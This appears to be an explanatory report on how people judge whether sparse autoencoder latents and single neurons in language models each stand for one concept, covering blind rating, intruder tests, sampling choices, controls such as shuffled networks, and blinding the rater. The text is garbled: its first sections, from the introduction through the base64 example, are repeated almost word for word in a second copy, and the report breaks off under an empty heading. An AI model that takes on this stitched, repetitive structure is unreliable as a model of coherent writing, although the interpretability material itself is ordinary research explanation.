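# Human tests of whether sparse autoencoder latents and single neurons each stand for one thing: blind rating and intruder detection

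## Neurons, latents and why people are asked to judge them

A neural network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers stand for. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. In a language model, the activation changes with every token (a word or a piece of a word). Many of these researchers think that single neurons are hard to interpret, and that a small auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), yields units that are easier to understand. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge examples.

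### Neurons that respond to several things

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a deliberately tiny language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The model has one transformer layer, whose MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part that processes each token separately) contains 512 neurons. For each token, the MLP produces an activation vector of 512 numbers, none of them negative because a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A stretch of text on which a neuron's activation is above zero is an activating example for that neuron. The neuron's activation range runs from just above zero to its maximum activation.

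One of the 512 neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one kind of thing monosemantic. Image networks have polysemantic neurons too. In the classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An observer who sees that a polysemantic neuron is active cannot tell which of its triggers is present, and an experimenter who switches it off interferes with the network's handling of all of them.

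The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has a great many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each property of the text its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some interference where directions overlap. This works if the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly every input, because two overlapping properties then seldom occur together. Arabic script, for instance, makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Text is mostly in one language at a time, so languages can share neurons with little interference.

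*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that superposition may cause polysemantic neurons but is not the same thing as polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. To explain why, they give an example with four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token, and a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and this polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce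 a fully monosemantic language model, and instead decomposed the activations of an ordinary one.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions taken from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the activation vector at one token (512 numbers in the Anthropic model), and b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each d_i is a direction of length one in the same space, and f_i(x) measures how strongly that direction is present at this token. A latent is one entry of the dictionary together with its activation f_i(x) on each input. Many papers call a latent a "feature", a word also used for the property of the text that the latent is supposed to track.

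The part of the SAE that computes the activations is the encoder:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)_i

The encoder subtracts b from the activation vector, multiplies the result by a learned weight matrix W_e with one row per latent, adds a vector of learned offsets b_e, and sets negative values to zero. The subscript i outside the bracket denotes the entry for latent i. Like a neuron in this model, a latent is either off or on to some degree, so it has its own activating examples and activation range. People can therefore judge latents and neurons with the same test, and "unit" here means whatever is being judged.

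Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to minimize the squared distance between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the latents' activations. The penalty is the sum of those activations multiplied by a constant λ, which sets its strength. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents, eight for each neuron.

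The second term favours latents with one meaning. Suppose the network marks Korean text with a direction k and HTTP requests with a direction h, at right angles to each other, and the two are never present at once. An SAE with separate latents for k and h can rebuild a Korean token with one active latent, which makes the second term 1 (leaving λ aside). An SAE that has learned a blend halfway between k and h must correct it with a second latent, and the two activations add up to √2, about 1.41. Separate latents therefore give a lower penalty, provided the dictionary has room for them. The dictionary has to be larger than the layer because, with only 512 entries for thousands of properties, some properties would have to share an entry.

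The argument assumes that the layer's activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, and it doesn't determine how finely the SAE will split concepts into latents. The Anthropic group found one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits, when the SAE had 512 latents, and three when it had 4,096.

An SAE also loses some of the information in the activations it reconstructs. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the reconstruction from their 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of what the MLP layer contributes to its predictions. That loss seems worth accepting only if the latents are much easier to understand than the neurons, and researchers still dispute how much easier they are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that nobody knows how much SAEs improve on neurons, because work on circuits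 (the chains of units through which a network computes an answer) has rarely included neurons as a baseline. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate what an MLP layer computes. They found that in the late layers of 13 open-source transcoders, a substantial fraction of the active latents closely match a single neuron of the original layer.

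### Why the judges are human

In most of machine learning, researchers can tell whether a method works from its loss on fresh data. An SAE's loss measures how closely its reconstruction matches the activations and how sparse its latents are, but not whether the latents mean anything. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, which could assign a latent to every point in the space. It would reconstruct everything perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but have no interesting structure.

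Bricken and colleagues looked for a better metric. They tried a measure from information theory, which favors the dictionary that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The measure did not generally agree with their own sense of which latents were interpretable. Some SAEs with hundreds of latents active at a time scored better than sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. The group eventually relied on several indicators, including reading the examples, and wrote that they "do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment".

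People are also asked as a matter of principle. Calling a latent interpretable means claiming that people can make sense of it, so at some point somebody has to check with people. Paulo and Belrose (2026) take this view in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, treating human evaluation as the gold standard and accepting a language model as a judge only to the extent that its verdicts agree with those of humans. Language models can judge far more units than any person has the patience for, but this makes human tests more important, because the models' verdicts have to be checked against them.

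Two kinds of test recur. In blind rating, a person reads activating examples of a unit without knowing whether it is a latent, a neuron or a control, forms an interpretation, and scores how well the examples fit it. An invented case: the rater sees "the crate weighed 40 *kg*", "simmer for 20 *minutes*" and "a cable 3 *metres* long", with the word on which the unit is active in italics. She writes "units of measurement" and gives a high score. Had the examples been a citation, a line of dialogue and a scrap of Korean, she might have found nothing to write. (In the Anthropic study, the one rater scored latents far above neurons.)

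In an intruder test, which goes back to experiments with lists of words, the person gets several examples that activate the unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not belong. With five examples, guessing gives 20% accuracy. For the same imaginary latent, a trial might look like this:

1. stir in 250 *ml* of cold milk
2. the ridge path runs for 12 *miles*
3. her brother sold the *piano* in March
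4. a parcel of just under 3 *kg*
5. wait 40 *minutes* before sanding

The intruder is the piano. It also has a highlighted word, so that the participant cannot identify it by a missing highlight. The participant does not have to say what the other four have in common.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that a unit "means something" may be claiming that its activating examples share something, that a person can describe what they share, or that the network uses it. One of these claims can be true of a unit when another is false.

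The examples that activate a latent can have something in common before anybody can say what it is. Two of the three base64 latents were easy to describe: one prefers letters and the other digits. Bricken and colleagues could see no obvious rule for the third. Their first clue was that it responds particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the strings that activate it most strongly and found ordinary readable text, which the top examples of the other two latents did not contain. I suspect few participants in an intruder test would have noticed this, as hardly anyone decodes base64 by eye, so a failed test may reflect the limits of the judge as well as the unit.

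## Neurons, latents and why people are asked to judge them

A neural network, such as a language model, turns its input into a long list of numbers at each layer. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. In a language model, that value changes with every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers stand for. Many of them think single neurons are hard to interpret, and that a small auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), yields units that are easier to understand. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge examples.

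### Neurons that respond to several things

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a deliberately tiny language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). It has one transformer layer, whose MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part that processes each token's numbers separately) contains 512 neurons. At each token, the MLP produces an activation vector of 512 numbers, none of them negative because the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. A stretch of text on which a neuron's activation is above zero is an activating example for that neuron, and the neuron's activation range runs from just above zero to its maximum activation.

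One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to one kind of thing monosemantic. Image networks also have polysemantic neurons, such as one in the classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons are hard to study because seeing that one is active doesn't show which of its triggers is present, and switching it off affects the network's response to all of them.

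The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent each property of the text by its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some interference where directions overlap. This works if the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly every input, because two properties with overlapping directions will then rarely occur together. For instance, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, and the neuron that best tracks it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Text is mostly in one language at a time, so languages can share neurons with little interference.

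*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that superposition may cause polysemantic neurons but is not the same thing as polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. To show why, they consider a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and gives equal probability to three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the prediction error that training reduces) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing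 the architecture would not produce a fully monosemantic language model, and they decomposed the activations of an ordinary one instead.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions taken from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the activation vector at one token (512 numbers in the Anthropic model), and b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each d_i is a direction in the same space, with length one, and f_i(x) measures how strongly that direction is present at this token. A latent is one entry of the dictionary together with its activation f_i(x) on each input. Many papers call it a "feature", a word also used for the property of the text that the latent is supposed to track.

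The part of the SAE that computes the activations is the encoder:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)_i

The encoder subtracts b from the activation vector, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights W_e with one row per latent, adds a vector of learned offsets b_e, and sets anything negative to zero. The subscript i outside the bracket picks out the entry for latent i. Like a neuron in this model, a latent is either off or on to some degree, so it has its own activating examples and activation range. Researchers can therefore put latents and neurons through the same test, and this report uses "unit" to mean either one.

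Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to minimize the squared distance between x and its reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations. The constant λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents, eight for each neuron.

A penalty on activations favors latents with one meaning, provided the dictionary has room for them, because separate latents give a smaller total penalty than blended ones. Suppose the network marks Korean text with a direction k and HTTP requests with a direction h, the two directions are at right angles, and both are never present at once. An SAE with separate latents for k and h can rebuild a Korean token of strength 1 with one active latent, for a penalty of 1 (leaving λ aside). An SAE that has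 learned a blend halfway between k and h needs a second latent to correct the blend, and the two activations add up to √2, about 1.41. This is also why the dictionary should be larger than the layer. With only 512 entries for thousands of properties, some properties would have to share an entry.

The argument depends on the layer's activations being sums of a few meaningful directions, and it doesn't determine how finely the SAE will divide a concept among latents. In an SAE with 512 latents, the Anthropic group found one for base64, and in an SAE with 4,096 they found three. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits.

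Replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction also makes the model worse. When Bricken and colleagues did this for an MLP layer, using 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. That seems worth accepting only if the latents are much easier to understand than the neurons, and researchers still dispute how large the gain is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that recent work on circuits (the chains of units through which a network computes an answer) has left neurons out as a baseline, so nobody knows how much SAEs add. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP layer computes. Across 13 open-source transcoders, a substantial fraction of the latents active in late layers closely matched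 a single neuron.

### Why the judges are human

In most of machine learning, researchers can judge a method by its loss on fresh data. An SAE's loss measures how accurately it reconstructs the activations and how sparsely its latents activate, but not whether the latents are meaningful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder has unlimited latents and activates only one at a time. Its latents could be so densely spread that every activation vector lies next to one. The autoencoder would then be as sparse as possible and reconstruct everything perfectly, but its latents would have no interesting structure.

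Bricken and colleagues looked for a better metric and tried one from information theory, under which the best dictionary minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data. It did not generally agree with their judgment of which latents were interpretable. SAEs with hundreds of latents active at a time could score better than sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. The group eventually relied on several indicators together, including reading the examples, and wrote that they "do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment".

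Human judgments are also needed in principle, because calling a latent interpretable means claiming that people can make sense of it, and someone eventually has to check that with people. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, treat human evaluation as the gold standard and accept a language model as a judge only insofar as its verdicts correlate strongly with those of humans. Language models can judge far more units than any person would have the patience to, but researchers need the human tests to know whether to trust the models' verdicts.

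Two kinds of test recur. In blind rating, a person reads activating examples of a unit without knowing whether it is a latent, a neuron or a control, forms an interpretation, and scores how well the examples fit it. An invented case: the rater sees "the crate weighed 40 *kg*", "simmer for 20 *minutes*" and "a cable 3 *metres* long", with the word on which the unit is active in italics. She writes "units of measurement" and gives a high score. Had the examples been a citation, a line of dialogue and a scrap of Korean, she might have found nothing to write. (In the Anthropic study, the one rater scored latents far above neurons.)

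In an intruder test, which goes back to experiments with lists of words, the person gets several examples that activate the unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not belong. With five examples, guessing gives 20% accuracy. For the same imaginary latent, a trial might look like this:

1. stir in 250 *ml* of cold milk
2. the ridge path runs for 12 *miles*
3. her brother sold the *piano* in March
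4. a parcel of just under 3 *kg*
5. wait 40 *minutes* before sanding

The intruder is the piano example. It also has a highlighted word, because a missing highlight would identify it as the intruder. The participant does not have to say what the other four examples have in common.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a unit "means something" may be claiming that the examples that activate it share something, that a person can put the shared thing into words, or that the network uses it. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

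The examples that activate a latent can share a property that nobody can yet name, as one of three base64 latents shows. One of the three prefers letters and another prefers digits, but Bricken and colleagues could at first see no obvious rule for the third. The first clue was that it responds particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the strings that activate it most strongly and found readable text, which the top examples of the other two latents did not contain. Participants in an intruder test would probably have missed this too, because hardly anyone can decode base64 by eye, so a unit can fail a human test because the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

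A person may also sort the examples correctly without being able to say what they have in common. Paulo and Belrose count such a latent as interpretable, because they require only that a human can distinguish activating from non-activating examples. In the preprint of the same work, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), they had required the person to "intuitively" understand the latent's meaning and thereby tell the examples apart. The later wording fits the intruder test better, since the test records correct choices but doesn't measure understanding. In blind rating, by contrast, a low score may mean either that the examples have nothing in common or that the rater couldn't put what they share into words.

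Whether the network uses a latent is a separate question. An SAE learns from activations alone, so a latent could reflect some regularity of the text that shows up in the layer but has no effect on what the model does afterwards. Reading activating examples can't settle this, so a researcher has to intervene on the latent. When Bricken and colleagues set the activation of their Arabic-script latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, which is decent evidence that the latent matters there.

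Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that the words that trigger a latent can differ greatly from its effect on the output. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google, and raised the activation of single latents while the model wrote. One latent fires strongly on the word "primary". Raising it moderately did not steer the text, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school" over and over. Raising another latent, in a later layer, led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but none of the tokens that activate this latent most strongly were among the hair-related words it promotes. Few of the latents they sampled had both a direction that closely matched their trigger words and a strong effect on the output. A rater who sees only the triggers could therefore judge the "primary" latent easy to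 interpret and struggle to interpret the hair latent.

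## Choosing the units, the controls and what to hide from the rater

Researchers have to decide which units to show, what to compare them with and what to keep from the raters. These decisions can create or hide a difference between latents and neurons, however careful the raters are.

### Drawing the sample

Papers about SAEs tend to open with their best latents. Bricken and colleagues examined four in detail, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew, and said they had picked them because they are easy to analyze. Hand-picked examples show that an SAE can find clean latents, but not that clean latents are common. To learn what the typical latent is like, the group had a rater score a random set of latents and neurons.

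A random sample of latents is rarely drawn from the whole dictionary. Of the 4,096 latents in the Anthropic SAE, 168 were dead, meaning that no token in a sample of 100 million activated them. Another 292 belonged to an "ultralow density" cluster, whose members were each active on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Bricken and colleagues left out both kinds. Nobody can rate a dead latent, because it has no activating examples. An ultralow-density latent has some, but fewer than 100 in a sample of that size. They suspect that the ultralow-density latents are a by-product of SAE training and do not reflect anything in the network.

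They may be right, but the filter is related to the outcome. The group's impression was that almost all latents in the main density cluster are interpretable and almost none in the ultralow one are. Leaving out the ultralow cluster therefore raises the average share of interpretable latents, and the result applies only to latents that passed the filter. In this SAE the effect is modest. The 460 missing latents are 11% of the dictionary, so if raters could interpret 90% of the rest and none of the missing ones, they could interpret 80% of the whole dictionary.

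The effect can be much larger. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found no dead latents, but more than half fell into an ultralow-frequency cluster. Nearly all the latents in that cluster had almost the same encoder weights, and he could not work out what their shared direction meant. With a dictionary like his, the same 90% would fall to less than 45%.

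Nanda also set his cutoff at one token in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than Anthropic's. Latents in the Anthropic SAE typically have densities between one in a thousand and one in a million, so his cutoff would have removed many that the Anthropic group kept. In some large dictionaries the two clusters overlap, so density alone cannot separate them. It is safer to fix the rule before the rating starts, apply it to neurons as well, and mix a few of the excluded latents in with the rest. Rating these few takes little extra work and avoids having to guess what the excluded latents are like.

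A uniform draw also gives every latent the same chance of selection, whether it is active on one token in a thousand or one in a million. That suits a claim about the typical dictionary entry. To estimate how often a latent active on a given token will make sense, researchers should draw latents in proportion to how often they are active, because the frequent ones account for far more of the activations.

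### Making latents and neurons comparable

Latents and neurons should come from the same layer, with examples from the same corpus. The layer matters because units in later layers tend to respond to less literal properties of the text, so latents from an early layer could score higher than neurons from a late one for reasons unrelated to the SAE. The Anthropic comparison meets this condition because its SAE was trained on the same neurons that its latents are compared with. Many later SAEs decompose the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, so comparing their latents with MLP neurons also means comparing two different parts of the network.

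Even within one layer, comparing 4,096 latents with 512 neurons favors the latents. A larger dictionary can have narrower latents, and it may cover one concept several times. In one of the larger Anthropic dictionaries, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If all of them are easy to interpret, they count as more than a hundred successes, though they may not be as many separate discoveries. Comparing Anthropic's smallest SAE with the neurons, 512 units of each, would show how much of the advantage depends on size. That comparison would also be flawed, because small dictionaries contain many latents that are easy to interpret simply because they respond to a single token.

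Outside the Anthropic model, neurons can take negative values. Nanda's model replaces ReLU with GELU, a smoother function whose output can dip to about −0.17, and in the gated MLPs of many recent language models a neuron can be strongly negative. Coordinates of the residual stream can also have either sign. Suppose one is strongly positive on legal text and strongly negative on recipes. A rater will call it polysemantic if shown examples from both ends, but monosemantic if shown only the positive end. It is probably fairest to judge the two ends as separate units, because an SAE could also assign them to separate latents. Either way, researchers need to say what "active" means for a neuron.

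### The trouble with matching on density

Neurons are active far more often than latents. In the random text that Bricken and colleagues used for automated scoring, the average latent was at zero on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%. (The 88% seems inconsistent with the densities above, since a latent active on one token in a thousand should be at zero on 99.9% of them, but latents are clearly active less often than neurons.) A unit that is active on nearly half of all tokens can hardly be specific to Arabic script. Should a fair test remove this difference?

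One argument for equalizing density between latents and neurons is that sparsity alone might make a unit seem to stand for one thing. If any rarely active unit gets a good score, the SAE's good scores show only that its latents are sparse. The argument against is that low density is part of what an SAE is supposed to achieve, so equalizing it removes some of the effect the comparison was meant to measure.

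Matching can also fail if it leaves only units that are hard to interpret. This happened in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), which used a language model to do the intruder test on latents from Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. The paper compared stable with unstable latents, rather than latents with neurons. Stable latents are those that reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. The first comparison matched the most and least stable latents on how often they were active, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable, so neither group could do well.

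Jedryszek and Crook then drew 150 latents from a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, of which 141 passed a further density screen. Of these, 9 of the 17 stable latents passed the intruder test, compared with 8 of the 124 others. They warn that the size of this gap shouldn't be taken as typical, because they chose the band knowing where stability helps. The results are consistent with a separate check against known protein annotations, which used no language model and showed no advantage for stability among the fifth of latents that were active most often.

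Matching latents and neurons by density would run into the same difficulty, because their densities overlap mainly among the most frequently active latents and the least frequently active neurons, which are not typical of either kind. A null result from such a sample would be weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Another option is to count a neuron as active only above a threshold that makes it as sparse as a latent, but then the rater sees only the neuron's strongest activations, where a polysemantic neuron can seem to stand for one thing. It seems better to plot the two density distributions first, make the main comparison without matching, and then compare scores within density bands that contain enough units of both kinds.

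### Controls that set a floor and a ceiling

Comparing the scores of latents and neurons shows which are higher, but not how high a meaningless unit would score. The simplest control is a set of random examples, each with a random word highlighted. Some raters will find a pattern even in these, so the average score for such sets is the baseline. If a neuron scores no higher than that, the test gives no evidence that it has a meaning.

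Raw single tokens serve as the opposite kind of control. The researcher invents a unit that is active whenever the word "file" appears and never otherwise, then shows its examples in the same format as the rest. Raters should find it perfectly consistent, although building it required no neural network. If latents score as well as these invented units, raters may be scoring them highly for tracking single words.

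Comparing latents with random directions tests whether the SAE's training made its latents more likely to stand for one thing. The researcher picks a random direction in the layer's activation space, measures how far each activation vector extends along it, and sets a threshold so that the resulting unit is about as sparse as a latent. Activation vectors for similar texts lie near one another, so even a random direction may sometimes pick out a recognizable kind of text.

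Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs with random parts and scored them with a language model. The model wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of its top-activating examples. A second copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 other sequences activate the latent. Half of them did, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. For an SAE trained on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 200 randomly chosen latents averaged 0.90. In a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points, the average was 0.88.

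That result is weaker evidence about random directions than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any direction the SAE might learn is nearly at right angles to a random one, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder was also unconstrained, and it alone determines which texts activate a latent and so which examples a rater sees.

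The version with a frozen random encoder is the more relevant control, because its activation patterns come from random directions and training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. Roughly 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. So random directions produce some units that a language model can describe, but at a much lower rate than a trained SAE. No people rated these latents, and descriptions based on top-activating examples may make them seem more interpretable than they are.

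### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

An SAE can also find clean latents in a network whose weights are random, because the latents may reflect regularities already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a weighted sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the possible directions and z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE could still recover z from the output. A layer's nonlinear function complicates this but doesn't necessarily destroy the structure.

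Bricken and colleagues tested the possibility by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained model. They trained an SAE on the shuffled model and found many latents that respond to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a period. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the group found no interpretation of these that made much sense.

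Automated scoring gave the shuffled model's latents a higher median than the trained model's, because single-token latents are easy to predict. When single-token latents were excluded, the trained model's latents scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as neurons. The human rater preferred the trained model's latents overall, but his rubric awarded points for sensible effects on the model's output, and a shuffled model's latents cannot get those points. So some of the human result comes from the rubric rather than the examples.

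Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to larger models, the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. The other two had their weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but only one of them also had its embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) replaced. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a repeated token had a different input vector each time.

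Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model with 70 billion parameters described each latent and then judged whether highlighted words in other examples fitted the description. In the largest model they studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as a case where automated scores did separate trained from random networks. That is hard to reconcile with the study's appendix, which reports a higher median for the shuffled network.

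The latents themselves were less alike than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how a latent's activation spreads over different tokens with the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation, in its top examples, that falls on token t. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and a latent spread evenly over eight has log 8. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In random ones it stayed lower, and the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to fit. Only the trained models had latents that covered many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

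Replacing the automated judge with people would not necessarily make the re-randomized models look worse. One latent from such a model has top examples that include the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, the word "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, each with the fragment "lat" highlighted. The language model described the latent vaguely as nouns and adjectives in various contexts, but a person would probably spot the three letters at once and give it a high score for consistency.

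Some replies still blamed the judge. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but thought that the automated pipeline explained part of them. An earlier study of chess also found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that in language a rare idea usually comes with rare words, whereas in chess a knight fork need not be rare on the board. They claim only that a high average score cannot show that SAEs learn something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

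A human test should include latents from a shuffled or random network and report single-token latents separately. If the latents score higher than neurons, that alone would not show that they reflect something the network learned.

### What the rater must not see

A rater who knows that a unit is a latent may try harder to find a pattern in it. Hiding the words "latent" and "neuron" is easy, but the Anthropic group's labels would also reveal the type, since a latent is called something like "A/1/2357" and a neuron "A/neurons/32". So would a density figure, a histogram of activations, or a list of the neurons that contribute to a latent's direction.

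The highlighting is harder to disguise. Anthropic's display shows nine tokens at a time, the chosen one and four on either side. At the activation rates reported for random text, a neuron would be active on about four of the nine and a latent on about one. After a few dozen examples, a rater could learn to tell neurons from latents by the amount of color. Highlighting only the chosen token removes this clue but hides the unit's activity on the surrounding tokens.

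Output weights, which show which next tokens a unit makes more likely, can also reveal to raters what type of unit they are scoring. The Anthropic rubric uses these weights, and they carry information about meaning. But when a language model had to pick out a unit's promoted tokens from its description, it was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, so a sensible list of output tokens suggests that the unit is a latent. For a shuffled network the lists are close to random, which can reveal that the unit is a control. Raters could score the activating examples first and see the output tokens only after that score is fixed.

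In intruder tests, the display can also reveal which example is the intruder, even if it doesn't reveal the unit type. Jedryszek and Crook showed their judge stretches of protein centered on the point where the latent was most active, so the middle position was always highlighted in genuine examples. If they had placed the intruder's highlights at random, a rule that picks the example with an unmarked middle would have been right 80.4% of the time without using the protein itself. Instead, they copied a highlight pattern from another genuine example onto the intruder, and a rule based only on highlight positions was then right 20.4% of the time, about chance. The number of highlights still gave a small clue. The judge was right 48% of the time when the intruder's highlight count was the odd one out, and 32% otherwise.

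The same check works for blind rating. Before the study starts, a few people can look at the display with every word greyed out, so that only the highlights and layout remain, and guess whether each unit is a latent or a neuron. If they are right more than 50% of the time, the display needs fixing.

Raters can also recognize what they are looking at without a label. Adam Jermyn, the blind rater in the Anthropic study, was one of its authors. He had helped write the rubric and worked on the analysis of how latents split in larger dictionaries. Someone with that background may remember particular latents or know what latents generally look like. He also had an interest in the result, which may not have affected his scores but makes them less convincing to outsiders. Outside raters avoid both problems. If the material requires an expert, as with DNA or code, the expert can at least come from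 another group.

The order of the items matters too, because raters get tired and their standards shift as they see more examples. If they score all the latents before the neurons, this shift becomes part of the measured difference between the two. Mixing latents, neurons and controls in a new random order for each rater turns the shift into noise. The language model in the Boltz-1 study was right 28% of the time when the intruder came first and 40% when it came last, but the order was random, so this did not favor any latent.

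Finally, raters can guess each unit's type after scoring it, as a check on the blinding. A rater who expects latents to be cleaner will call every clean unit a latent, and if latents really are cleaner, many of those guesses will be right even with perfect blinding. The useful comparison is therefore among units with the same score. If raters can still tell latents from neurons there, something other than the clarity of the examples is revealing the type.

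### A short checklist

- Fix the exclusion rules before rating, and report how many latents they remove.
- Draw units at random from one layer, with examples from one corpus, and include a few excluded latents that still have examples.
- Define "active" for neurons that can be negative.
- Look at both density distributions before matching on density.
- Mix in random examples, single tokens, random directions and latents from a shuffled network.
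- Use one display for everything, and test it with the words greyed out.
- Recruit raters from outside the project, and give each one a different random order.
- Ask for a guess at the unit type after each score, and compare guesses among units with equal scores.

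## What raters miss when they see only the strongest activations

Once researchers have chosen the units, they must decide which examples to show raters. The simplest choice is the ten or twenty on which each unit is most active. Automatic methods for describing image neurons tend to use a similar selection. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that Network Dissection, an influential early method, and its successors look only at the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations.

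Top-activating examples are quick to read and tend to look consistent, but they are a small and unusual part of what a unit responds to. A rater who sees only these examples may think a unit with several meanings has only one. Bricken and colleagues saw this as a weakness in their earlier work, so in the Anthropic study they showed the rater examples from the whole activation range.

### A neuron with two meanings

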